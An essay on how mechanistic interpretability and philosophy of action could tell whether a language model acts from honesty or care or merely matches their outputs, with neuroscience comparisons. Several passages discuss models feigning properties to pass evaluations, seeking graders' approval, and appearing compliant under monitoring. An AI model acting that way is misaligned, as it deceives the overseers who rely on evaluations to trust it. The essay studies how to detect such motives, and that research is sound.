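# Mechanistic interpretability criteria for attributing motives to neural networks

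## Acting from a value and merely matching its outputs

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what neural networks do by studying the computations inside them. A network learns these computations from data, and its developers, who design the training, almost never know what mechanisms it produces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard: someone who understands these mechanisms can predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or control it better. Much of the field's work has dealt with small, well-defined tasks, such as recalling a fact or adding two numbers. It is harder to use the same tools to find out why a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gives an honest or kind answer. The answer may come from honesty or kindness, or from something else that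 happens to produce the same words.

Attributing a motive to a network means claiming that some internal state favours an outcome and helps explain why the network acts to bring it about. Philosophers disagree about what such a state would have to be like. A system *acts from a value* when it does what the value recommends because of that value, rather than for another reason that favours the same act. It shows *output conformity* when it produces the outputs the value recommends, whatever the reason. For example, a shopkeeper can charge fair prices for years without anyone learning whether he does so because he values fairness.

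### Just acts and just people

Aristotle came to the distinction in the *Nicomachean Ethics* through a puzzle. He held that people become just by doing just acts, but it seems that anyone who does just acts must already be just. He begins his reply by observing that a person can produce a grammatical sentence by chance or at someone else's suggestion, and is a grammarian only when the sentence comes from his own knowledge of grammar.

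Aristotle held that the product of a craft is good if it has the right qualities, but that an act with the right qualities is done justly only if the agent knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from "a firm and unchangeable character". He thought that knowledge matters little here and that the other two conditions are all-important. No single act can show an observer that the condition on character holds. Aristotle looked for signs beyond the act. For example, he thought that someone who abstains from bodily pleasures is temperate if he is glad to abstain, but not if he resents it.

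He also thought that repeated acts build the character that later produces such acts. Developers who train a model on good answers rely on a similar assumption, though training may not shape a network the way practice shapes a child.

The shopkeeper example comes from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*. A prudent merchant with a busy trade keeps one price for everybody, so a child pays the same as anyone else. The customers are served honestly, but Kant denied that this is enough to credit the merchant with principles of honesty, since his own advantage required the fair price. Kant said that the merchant acts in conformity with duty but not from duty. He thought this difference is much harder to notice when the person also enjoys doing the right thing. He judged that the kindness of people who delight in spreading joy, however amiable, has no true moral worth. It first gains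 such worth when grief has taken away their sympathy and they still help, from duty alone.

Many readers find that last verdict too harsh. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, kept the judgement on the grocer and dropped the one on sympathy. On her account, a person deserves praise for a right act when she does it for the reasons that make it right. If two people give the same sum to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other purely because her accountant urged it, they do not deserve the same praise, even though their gifts are equally desirable. Arpaly considers the grocer's fair pricing a kind of accident, though not because the profit motive is unreliable. His good conduct would still look accidental in a world where an invisible hand always made profit-seeking lead to right action. It is like the good taste of a reader who picks up *Lolita* for the scandal and happens to read a superior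 novel.

Arpaly also distinguished responding to moral reasons from wanting to be moral, using two cases. Ron is an extremist who thinks that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. He would like to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He earns no credit, because her ethnicity is morally irrelevant. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. On Arpaly's reading, Huck cannot turn Jim in because he has come to perceive Jim as a person like himself, so he acts for a good moral reason without knowing it. Arpaly added that an act deserves more praise the deeper the concern behind it, and that rough signs of depth include what a person feels, what they notice, and how much it takes to stop them from acting.

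Arpaly's account is in one respect easier to apply to a machine than Kant's, because it does not require the agent to believe, or be able to report, that the act is right. Huckleberry wrongly explains his own conduct as weakness of will. A language model's explanation of its own answer could also be wrong, making its motive seem better or worse than it is. As in Ron's case, a network might also contain something that works as a commitment to doing right but is attached to the wrong features of the situation. Arpaly treats concern as a form of desire but leaves open what desires are. That omission matters much more for networks than for people, who plainly have desires.

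### Where two motives part

In Kant's example of the lying promise, a person in a tight spot may decide not to lie because the loss of trust could harm him more than the lie would help. But Kant observed that to desert a maxim of prudence "can sometimes be very advantageous", so this person stays truthful only as long as the calculation supports it. Similarly, the merchant would lose his reason to charge a fair price if he moved from the busy market to a lonely road, where travellers pass once and never compare prices. No one could have predicted this from his old sales ledger, because an honest merchant's ledger would have looked the same.

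If two motives recommend the same act in every situation observed so far, both predict the observed behaviour, and more observations of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Only a situation in which they recommend different acts, or another kind of evidence, can do so. After release, language models meet many situations that no tester tried, including ones in which nobody is checking or the user cannot judge the answer. Sharkey and colleagues warn that studying only inputs and outputs may miss dangerous behaviour, and that the problem grows when training gives models an incentive to feign some property to pass an evaluation.

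This practical worry would disappear if Arpaly's invisible hand ensured that profit and fairness never diverged. Customers would then have nothing to fear from the grocer, although he would deserve no more praise than before. Similarly, a developer who could guarantee that honesty and approval always coincide would have much less reason to care which of them motivated the model, but nobody knows how to guarantee that for a system that talks with strangers about any topic.

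Some developers now try to give their models good motives. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values its Claude models should have, Anthropic says it prefers to cultivate "good values and judgment over strict rules". By good values it means genuine care and ethical motivation, combined with practical wisdom. Fortune (2026) reported the change as a move away from a simple list of principles. A model trained this way would give good answers whether it had acquired these values or learned only what good answers look like.

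### How a language model acquires a character

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a vast body of mostly human writing and learns to predict what comes next. After each prediction, training slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, to make the actual continuation more likely. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out that predicting this writing well probably requires representing what people feel to some degree, because a frustrated customer phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one.

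In the second stage, post-training, developers teach the model to write the replies of one particular character, typically an AI assistant that is helpful, harmless and honest. Often, people or other models grade its answers, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author writing a character in a novel. Developers cannot specify what the character should do in every scenario, so the model fills the gaps with what it learned about human behaviour in pretraining.

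A model may therefore give a good answer for at least two reasons that have no obvious connection to good values: it has learned how decent people talk, and its training rewarded whatever graders liked.

### One warning, four explanations

Sofroniew and colleagues studied how the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. In one of their prompts, a user has just put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency on a coworker's recommendation and asks what the assistant thinks. The reply opens "I'm concerned about this decision" and turns to the critical issues. The researchers sampled only the first twenty tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but the full reply would plausibly say that new cryptocurrencies often collapse, that nobody should hold a whole pension in one asset, and that the user should move some of the money soon.

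It is a good answer. Why did the model give it?

One explanation is honesty. The user asked for an opinion, and the model says the investment is very risky because it represents it that way. Under this explanation, the model would have been just as ready to give good news if the savings had gone somewhere safe.

Another possible motive is care, in which case the model gives the warning to keep this person from being poor in old age. Honesty and care usually favour the same advice, so people rarely need to separate them, but their aims differ. If the money were locked away for ten years and nothing could be done, honesty would still favour a frank answer to the question, while care might favour a gentler or vaguer one.

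Whether the warning counts against approval-seeking depends on whose approval the model seeks. Someone who has just made a large bet probably hopes to hear that it was clever, so a sycophantic model, one that tailors its answers to the user's beliefs, would have offered congratulations. The warning is therefore evidence against sycophancy, but not against a motive to please a grader. Graders of pension advice can be expected to prefer a sober warning to a cheerful reply, so a model seeking high grades would also write the warning.

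The last explanation does without any motive towards the truth, the user or the grader. Human writing contains a great many exchanges in which somebody announces a reckless investment and a sensible friend objects. A model that has learned to continue text, and has learned that the assistant plays the sensible friend, could produce the warning simply as the likely next lines of a familiar script. (Whether a broad enough skill of this kind would still fall short of virtue is a dispute in its own right.)

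All four explanations predict the model's reply. A longer reply would not do much to distinguish them, because warmth, detail and a closing offer to help the user rebalance are what a caring adviser would include, a grader would reward and a script would contain. Asking the model for its reasons has the same problem. An honest model would report its honesty or its concern, an approval-seeking model would give the same report because it sounds good, and a model following the script would give the reasons a sensible friend gives when asked why he objected.

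Varying the case is a better way to tell whether a model acts from concern for the user, a desire for approval or a learned script. If graders were known to reward enthusiasm, a model seeking approval would encourage the user. An equally serious danger in a form that no stock conversation covers would be harder for a script to handle. But each explanation can fit many results. A model that had learned that graders value candour would stay candid through many tests of honesty, and a script learned from most of what people have written would cover many unusual cases. More than one explanation can also be true. Kant's hard case was the person who has a duty to help and also likes helping, and a model could likewise have some concern for the user and some desire for high grades. The question then is how much each contributed to the answer, and whether either would have been enough alone.

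### Inside the network

Kant doubted that such questions could be settled in people. He held that moral worth depends on "inner principles, which one does not see", and that even the most strenuous self-examination cannot rule out a hidden impulse of self-love. Researchers with access to a neural network, by contrast, can record every number it computes on the way to an answer. They can also change any of those numbers and run the network again, but it is hard to know what the numbers mean.

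When a language model processes text, it turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands of entries long, and passes it through a stack of layers. The numbers that the model computes at a given layer and word position are its *activations*. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a running vector at each position connects the layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field's methods, describe this *residual stream* as the channel through which the parts of the network communicate. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at a single position. Both add their output to the stream:

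$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + h^{l}_{\text{attn}} + h^{l}_{\text{ffn}}$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the stream as it enters layer $l$, and the two $h$ terms are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine which token is likely to come next. Because the stream is a running sum, researchers can estimate how much each block added to the score of a word such as "concerned".

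A vector of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A *direction* is a line in that space along which some property of the text or of the model's behaviour varies. If $d$ is a unit vector along such a line, $x \cdot d$ measures how far the current activation $x$ lies along it. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models store concepts as directions. Sharkey and colleagues find good support for a weak version, in which some concepts correspond to directions, but cite evidence that the strong version, in which all concepts do, is false for some models.

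It would be convenient if each artificial neuron, the smallest unit of the network, stood for one concept. Mostly they do not. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and the leading explanation is that networks pack in more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly, but not quite, at right angles. Researchers therefore decompose the activations into *features*, units that are each active on some range of inputs. Their main tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features drawn from a very large set. Zhang and colleagues put the usual size of that set at 16 to 128 times the number of dimensions in the model's own vector. Training penalises two things at once, the error in the rewritten vector and the total activity of the features:

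$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^{2} + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_{1}$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rewritten vector, $a$ lists how active each feature is, and $\lambda$ sets the price of activity.

Decomposing a model's activations into features loses some of the information in them. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that used an autoencoder with 16 million features to reconstruct activations in OpenAI's GPT-4. When the reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. If whatever inclines a model to warn people about their pensions lies in the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, a search through the features will miss it. Sharkey and colleagues also concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature.

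### Reading activations and changing them

*Probing* is one of the four main techniques used in experiments on what causes a model's behavior. It trains a simple classifier to detect a property from the model's activations, such as whether the user is facing a serious loss. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output.

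The other three techniques intervene. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activations as the model runs, changing $x$ to $x + \alpha d$, and researchers observe how the behaviour changes as they vary $\alpha$. If subtracting a multiple of some direction turned the savings warning into mild encouragement, that would be evidence that the direction can influence the warning. It is often unclear how far such effects carry over to new settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), another survey, lists this as a weakness of steering and precision as a strength. *Ablation* removes a feature or direction from the activations, by setting it to zero or to its average value, to find out what depended on it.

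*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of the model into another. In the example that Sharkey and colleagues use, a researcher runs the model on "the capital of Italy is", saves its activations, and inserts some of them while the model processes the same sentence about France. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the inserted activations carried what made the difference. Zhang and colleagues write the effect of both ablation and patching as one subtraction,

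$$\Delta F = F(\text{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o)$$

in which $F$ is some measured output, such as the probability of "Rome", $o$ is the piece of the network under study, and $\tilde{o}$ is the value that the researcher puts in its place.

The size of that difference depends on the researcher's choices, including which two prompts to compare and which output to measure. Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda treat a patching result as evidence of a causal contribution under one set-up, not as a complete explanation of what the model is doing. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) adopts their advice for experiments on computer code.

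Prompts are especially hard to choose well when studying motives. A researcher might pair the cryptocurrency question with one from a user whose savings are in an insured bank account, patch between the two runs, and find the activations that change reassurance into warning. Those activations would probably relate to risk. But patching doesn't show what two runs share. Patching between prompts about the capitals of France and Italy, for example, doesn't show how the network represents that the answer is a city. Honesty could be missed in the same way, because an honest adviser warns the first user and reassures the second out of the same honesty. To detect it, the researcher needs two runs that differ in honesty and little else, and to build that pair she must already have some idea of what honesty in a network would be.

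## What would count as a motive inside a network

If a *motive* is an internal state that favours an outcome and helps to explain what the system does, then honesty would be a state that favours the listener ending up with an accurate picture, and care would be a state that favours the listener doing well. Neither state has to involve a feeling or a word for the outcome it favours. But the definition excludes several things that a researcher could find in a language model and mistake for a motive.

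A model can represent what a value requires without being motivated by that value. A swindler knows what honesty requires, since he has to avoid the statements that would give him away. Similarly, a model that can identify the franker of two pension warnings might still give the other one. Representing someone else's motive does not give a model that motive either. To predict what a devoted nurse in a story will do next, a model probably needs some representation of her devotion, but it need not share it, just as a biographer can follow a miser's reasoning without becoming miserly.

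A disposition can also exist without a representation. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, but it doesn't represent or favour that result. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) raises this possibility about a feature that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet and linked to sycophancy. Chalmers points out that a model can flatter people without using, or even having, the concept of sycophancy. The feature might mark a trait of the model's behaviour or an explicit goal of being sycophantic, and the published results do not show which. A flatterer with no concept of flattery could still have a motive if some state in him represented and favoured the other person's good opinion.

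### Acting because of a reason

To call honesty the motive for a model's warning is to claim that the model gave the warning *because* of honesty. Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) argued that, for people, this "because" is causal, at a time when many philosophers, influenced by Wittgenstein, denied that reasons are causes. For Davidson, a reason combines something a person wants with a belief about how to get it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, his argument rests on the fact that a person can have many reasons for an act and do it for only one of them. A son may have reason to telephone his mother both because he misses her and because he wants to borrow money, yet call only for the money. Davidson thought that this could be true only if wanting the money caused the call and missing her did not.

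Causal theories of this kind are possibly the most widely accepted theories of intentional action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They also suit the study of networks, where researchers can test for causes by intervening.

Davidson himself found a problem with the simple version. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and who knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want and belief caused him to loosen his grip, but he did not do so intentionally. Speaks (2009), in *Objections to Davidson's early causal theory*, therefore adds a condition to the theory. A person does something intentionally if she favours actions of some kind, believes that her action is of that kind, and this attitude and belief cause her "in the right way" to do it. Davidson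 despaired of spelling out what the right way is.

One partial check is to change which action would satisfy the want. Suppose the rope ran through a device that released the climber's companion only when the climber squeezed it. A climber who meant to drop his companion would squeeze, but the unnerved climber's hand would go slack as before, leaving his companion safe.

Something like the climber's case could occur in a network. Suppose that a model represents the danger to a user's savings, and that this representation makes its prose sombre. Sombre passages in its training text often lead up to a warning, so the model writes one. The representation of danger has then caused the same warning that care would have produced, but only through the tone of the prose. A researcher could test for this with a case in which the user is in danger and needs encouragement, such as a frightened investor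 about to sell a sound holding at a loss. A model acting out of care would reassure the investor that the holding is sound, whereas a model that warns only because its prose has turned sombre would warn again.

### Representations and attitudes

Chalmers wants researchers to explain AI systems by their *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as belief and desire directed at a proposition. Researchers would need to find more than which concepts are active, because a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They would also need to find the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system that represents a war might believe that one has broken out or might have war as its goal.

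To work out what a state represents, Chalmers draws on two principles that many theories of mental content share. According to the information principle, content depends on what the state correlates with, so a unit that becomes active in response to cats may represent cats. According to the use principle, content depends on what the state causes. The use principle matters more for desire. Roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring about that outcome if its beliefs were true. So a climber who wants to drop his companion, and understands the device, would squeeze.

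Chalmers does not think current methods reveal much about a network's goals. Researchers train a probe on cases where they already know the right answer, and he sees no obvious way to do this for goals without independent information about what the goals are. He also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing attitudes, which it would encode in its weights. A model might have a standing concern for honesty that does not appear in its activations while it converts a recipe to metric units, so failing to find the concern there would be weak evidence that the model lacks it.

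In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representation is strong. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes read the contents of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to change the represented board, the model's predicted moves changed too.

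Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models also have desires. Their greatest worry is that a small change in a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and it is hard to call something a desire if it guides behaviour only under one wording. Each conversation might produce a new agent with its own goals, or the shifting answers might all serve one stable goal, for which their example is pleasing the user. A stable goal of that kind would support the claim that models have desires, but the desire would be to please the user rather than to be honest.

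In an earlier paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann proposed four requirements for an internal state to count as a belief. The state should mostly be right about matters within the model's knowledge (accuracy). It should not mark both a sentence and its negation as true (coherence). It should work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and the model should rely on it in producing its output (use). According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Herrmann and Levinstein think it is still unclear whether any language model has beliefs.

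Uniformity and use apply easily to desires. Coherence applies in part, since people often want things that they cannot have together. Accuracy does not apply, because a desire for an honest answer is unsatisfied, not false, when the answer turns out dishonest. In the Othello experiment, researchers could compare the probe's readings with the real board, but they have no equivalent check for a desire. They have to establish what a desire is for by seeing what it drives the system to do, or by training a known motive into a model and checking whether their methods find it.

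Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, doubts that anyone will be able to read states such as beliefs and desires from a network in the foreseeable future. A brain decoder might one day detect the thought that the dog is on the mat, but it would be far harder to tell whether the person believes, desires or dreads this. Fleig-Goldstein proposes to look for commitments in behaviour instead, by checking whether a system still pursues an aim as well as its resources allow when its internal constraints change. Goldstein and Levinstein are more hopeful, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states. Fleig-Goldstein's objection is more serious for a researcher trying to read an unknown desire from a single pattern of activity than for one testing which of two particular motives, such as honesty and approval-seeking,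 better fits the evidence.

### Patterns of behaviour

Interpretationists deny that a belief or desire has to correspond to any particular internal state. Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender of this view, and Davidson held a version of it. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, state it as follows: a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions that are easy to derive and that cover a wide range of independently specifiable circumstances. An apple's desire to reach the ground is a poor explanation of why it falls, because nobody can say in advance when the apple will want this. A person's desire for coffee explains her behaviour much better, since it predicts that she will buy a cup, stop after several, and perhaps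 want another the next day.

On this view, there is already a case for attributing attitudes to language models. A model told that Lu is a professor of French history may add that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. An observer can easily predict these answers by supposing that the model believes what it was told about Lu, but would struggle to predict them from the weights. Lederman and Mahowald do not expect better interpretability to undermine this case, just as understanding the brain better would not show that people lack beliefs.

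Interpretationists can also use internal evidence, as a guide to the pattern that matters to them, because that pattern includes what the system would do in cases nobody has tried. An honest model and an approval-seeking one would give different answers in some of those cases, and experiments on the network can help show which answer the model would give. If two motives would produce the same behaviour in every possible case, an interpretationist sees no further fact about which one the system has, while a representationalist can still ask which internal state caused the behaviour. Defining a motive as an internal state means siding with the representationalist on this question.

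### Meaning, consciousness and conduct

Some philosophers think a state could have the right content and effects and still not be a motive. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, distinguishes *intrinsic intentionality*, in which a state is about something for the system itself, from the derived kind, which depends on outside interpreters. A thermometer's display is about the temperature only because people read it that way. Keshet thinks language models, too, have only derived intentionality. He finds nothing in predicting the next token and sampling from the probabilities that amounts to taking an action as one's own, and concludes that language models cannot bear moral responsibility.

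Functionalists reply that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, regardless of what the system is made of. Keshet answers that equivalence in inputs and outputs would not show that the states mean anything to the system. But functionalists also care about causal roles inside the system, and interpretability experiments can examine those. Goldstein and Levinstein respond to the related charge that a system trained to predict words can only match patterns. They argue that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text about it. Random sampling does not rule out motives either, because a motive could still shape the probabilities being sampled, for example by making a warning much more probable than congratulations.

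Keshet also claims that a model may defend keeping promises in one context and breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. Researchers can check this, and if it is true of a model, it would be hard to credit that model with a stable motive to keep promises. His main conclusion, though, is about responsibility. That requires more than a motive, since toddlers have motives but few people hold them morally responsible.

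Other critics require consciousness, the subjective feel of experience. Carissa Véliz, for example, calls algorithms "moral zombies" and holds that people are moved to act morally by imagining the pleasure or pain they might cause, which requires some experience of both. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, disagrees. On a popular account that goes back to Hume, a state is a desire because of how it combines with belief to produce action, whatever it feels like. Someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling anything in particular. Semler adds that most philosophers reject the idea that people act only for their own pleasure, so moral motivation need not depend on expecting a good feeling. A being without consciousness could want others to be well off, and might even have more desires about others than about itself, since it would get no pleasure from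 satisfying its own. Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, but claims to have at least shifted the burden of proof.

Chalmers avoids the dispute by widening the category to include states of systems without minds. A thermostat, for example, represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal, in some sense. He calls such states generalized propositional attitudes, and a motive defined by its content and effects can be one of them. Someone who believes real care includes feeling will think such a state is at most part of care.

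Brophy (2025) asks for less in *Black Box Deployed*. He assumes that language models have no moral agency and proposes ten criteria for judging whether they are fit for morally important work. These include agreement with widely accepted moral principles, sensitivity to context, and openness to correction. He judges models mainly by their observable behaviour and considers it a category error to demand full insight into their intentions. This approach is sensible for an organisation that must soon decide whether to use a model on its help desk. But Brophy warns that monitoring can encourage a model to appear compliant without being aligned. A model motivated by approval might meet all ten criteria until seeking approval conflicted with the user's interests.

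### Five tests for evidence of a motive

The accounts above suggest five tests, though none of these philosophers proposes them as a set.

The test of *content* requires the state to represent the value or its object. The object of care is someone's welfare, so a state that tracks harm to the user would qualify, but one that tracks the word "savings" would not. The test comes from Chalmers's information principle and from the conditions on representation that Goldstein and Levinstein collect from the literature.

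The test of *use* requires that changing the state changes what the model does, as editing the represented board did in Othello-GPT. A successful probe is therefore not enough to pass this test. Davidson required the same of reasons when he held that they must be causes.

Davidson's climber shows why a further test, *role*, is necessary. The state must act by favouring the choice, not only by affecting the wording. Suppose researchers suppress a state and a grave warning becomes a breezy one that still tells the user to sell. The behaviour depends on the state, but the advice does not. A change in the advice would be better evidence. The evidence would be stronger still if the state favoured whatever protects the user, supporting a warning in one case and encouragement in another. This test also draws on Chalmers's point that representing an outcome differs from having it as a goal.

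*Generality* means that the same state works across contexts. A state that makes a model candid about pensions should also make it candid about medical results and bad poems. If it produces candour only about money, it is at best a habit of being candid about money. This test follows from Goldstein and Levinstein's worry about instability, Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of uniformity, and the interpretationists' demand for predictions in a wide range of circumstances. The state need not determine what the model does every time, since, as Fleig-Goldstein observes, people can be committed to a norm and sometimes break it.

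Finally, the test of *discrimination* requires that the evidence would have looked different under a rival motive. It follows from Davidson's observation that people can have a reason for an act without acting on it. Probability theory makes the requirement precise. If $H$ is the hypothesis that honesty moved the model, $A$ the hypothesis that a desire for approval did, and $E$ the evidence, then

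$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(A \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid A)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(A)}$$

If the evidence is equally likely under both hypotheses, the middle fraction equals one and the odds don't change.

A state can pass the other four tests and fail this one. Researchers might find a state that tracks whether an answer is true, influences whether the model gives that answer, changes the substance as well as the tone, and works on every topic they try. An honest model would have such a state, but so would a model that wanted approval and had learned that its graders check facts. The second model would value truth only as a means to approval. If researchers convinced both models that the grader preferred a comforting falsehood, the state should lose much of its influence over the answer in the approval-seeking model but keep it in the honest one.

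## How neuroscience has tried to read motives from brains

Neuroscientists who study altruism also have to distinguish it from rival motives. *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism* (Orui, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) defines altruistic motivation as the drive to increase another person's welfare, and notes that people also help others to return a favour, protect a reputation or win approval. It reviews 45 experiments that measured brain activity or bodily responses such as heart rate, and classes 37 of the tasks as core cases of altruism, where someone typically gives something up for another's benefit. But the sacrifice alone doesn't show which of these motives the person had.

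To tell two motives apart, an experimenter needs people who do the same thing for different reasons, and must know each person's reason. Grit Hein and colleagues at the University of Zurich set up such an experiment in 2016.

### The same gift after two histories

Hein's team studied 34 people, 18 in an empathy group and 16 in a reciprocity group. Each subject sat between two partners who were secretly working for the experimenters. In the empathy group, the subject watched one partner receive painful shocks. In the reciprocity group, one partner gave up money to spare the subject from shocks. In each group, the other partner did neither and served as a baseline. Subjects in both groups received the same number of shocks, so their own pain could not explain a difference between the groups.

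Each subject then made a series of choices about money in an fMRI scanner, which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. In each round, they could take the larger payoff or give up some of it to benefit one of the partners. Both groups faced the same choices.

Subjects gave more often to the partner who had suffered or helped than to the baseline partner, and the increase was about the same in the two groups. A Bayesian analysis put the probability of an equal increase at 84%. The intended feelings also seemed to influence the giving, since people in the empathy group gave more often if they felt worse while watching the shocks, and people in the reciprocity group gave more often if they felt better about being spared.

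The researchers then trained a classifier to tell which group a person belonged to, testing it each time on someone whose data it had not seen. They tried it on several kinds of data:

| Data given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Increase in altruistic choices over baseline | 41% |
| Activity in three brain regions | 55.2% |
| Seven modelled connections and inputs | 68.4% |
| The three most informative connections | 77% |

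Neither of the first two results differed reliably from the 50% expected from guessing. A search of the whole brain also found no region whose activity differed between the groups, even at a very lenient threshold.

The classifier did better with estimates of how the three regions influence one another, which the team obtained by *dynamic causal modelling*. In this method, a researcher first draws a small diagram of regions and the arrows between them. Here the regions were the anterior cingulate cortex, the anterior insula and the ventral striatum, with four arrows between them and one into each from outside. In its simplest form, the model describes how activity changes over time as

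$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax + Cu$$

where $x$ lists the activity of the regions, $u$ is the outside input, $A$ holds the strengths of the arrows between regions, and $C$ holds the strengths of the arrows from outside. A computer uses these equations to predict the scanner's signal and adjusts the strengths until the prediction fits the recording. The strengths it finds depend on the diagram. If a region missing from the diagram drives two of the others, the model may attribute the resulting pattern to an arrow between those two.

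Hein's team estimated the seven connection strengths for each person's altruistic choices towards the induced partner and subtracted those for the baseline partner. The difference in the connection from the insula to the striatum distinguished the groups best. It was strongly positive when people gave to someone who had helped them, and slightly negative when they gave to someone they had seen in pain.

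### What the classifier had learned

With 34 subjects, an accuracy of 68.4% means about 23 correct answers, where guessing would give 17. A rough 95% interval for that accuracy is 53% to 84%. The method based on regional activity, which did not beat chance, got about 19 correct answers, only about four fewer than the method that did.

The 77% accuracy deserves less weight. The researchers ranked the seven components by how much each contributed to the classification, added them one at a time, and found that the first three gave the highest accuracy. Choosing the best of several combinations on the same small group of people tends to exaggerate accuracy, and the researchers did not test the chosen three on a new group.

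Behaviour was also more informative than the 41% suggests. When the classifier was given the number of gifts to the baseline partner as well as the increase, its accuracy rose to 64.2%, just short of statistical significance. Adding baseline data in the same way raised the accuracy for connections to 83%, so the brain data were still more predictive. The baseline probably helped because the two inductions worked on different people. Seeing a partner in pain increased giving only among subjects who had given little to the baseline partner, while a partner's help increased it only among those who were already generous.

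This creates a problem for the labels, which record what the experimenters did to each person, not why the person gave. Nine generous people in the empathy group did not give more after they watched the shocks. They may have given for the same reasons they gave to the baseline partner, but they were still labelled as cases of empathy. The modelled connections in the empathy group also did not differ significantly from those in the baseline condition. The classifier may therefore have learned to detect an effect of receiving help and to classify its absence as empathy. That effect need not be a desire to repay, because the connection from insula to striatum was stronger in people who liked their helper more, and people can like someone without feeling indebted to them.

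The design is still good for the test of discrimination, because the act is the same and the researchers tried to vary the motive. It would be more convincing if they could confirm each person's motive.

Another approach is to vary the stakes across each person's decisions. *Contribution of self- and other-regarding motives to (dis)honesty* used a game in which a lie could benefit the sender of a message and harm its receiver, and varied the gain and the harm independently. Both affected how often people lied. The effect of self-interest was associated with activity in lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex, and the effect of regard for others with activity in the right temporoparietal junction, among other areas. This design does not require assigning each person a single motive, but someone may avoid harming others to escape guilt as well as out of concern for them.

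### Honesty without visible effort

Greene and Paxton (2009), in *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions*, asked what happens when people pass up a chance to cheat. They compared two hypotheses: "Will", that honest people actively resist temptation, and "Grace", that they are not tempted. An honest person who fits the Grace hypothesis resembles Aristotle's temperate person, who is glad to abstain.

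Greene and Paxton scanned the brains of 35 people who won or lost a few dollars at a time by predicting coin flips. As a cover story, they said the experiment tested whether people could see into the future. In some rounds, subjects recorded their prediction before the flip. In others, they kept it to themselves and afterwards reported whether they had been right, so they could lie. The researchers couldn't identify individual lies, but they could infer that someone had lied from an improbably high success rate. They classed 14 subjects as dishonest, who claimed 84% accuracy on average, and 14 as honest, who claimed 52%. They left the other seven unclassified.

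The key comparison was between losses that honest subjects admitted when they could have lied and losses they could not have hidden. If they were resisting temptation, the first kind should have taken longer to admit and produced extra activity in regions linked to cognitive control, the ability to override an impulse. Honest subjects averaged 556 milliseconds for the first kind and 580 for the second, a difference well within chance, and showed no extra activity in those regions. Dishonest subjects took 800 milliseconds to admit a loss they could have hidden, against 611 for one they could not, and did show extra activity in the control regions.

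This null result is more convincing because the same comparison revealed strong activity in an equally large group of dishonest subjects. Greene and Paxton also lowered the threshold for the honest group and still found nothing, and they confirmed that the groups differed in several regions. The result is therefore good evidence against a large burst of self-control each time an honest subject accepted a loss. It cannot rule out a small burst or, as Greene and Paxton note, a struggle that subjects went through once, near the start.

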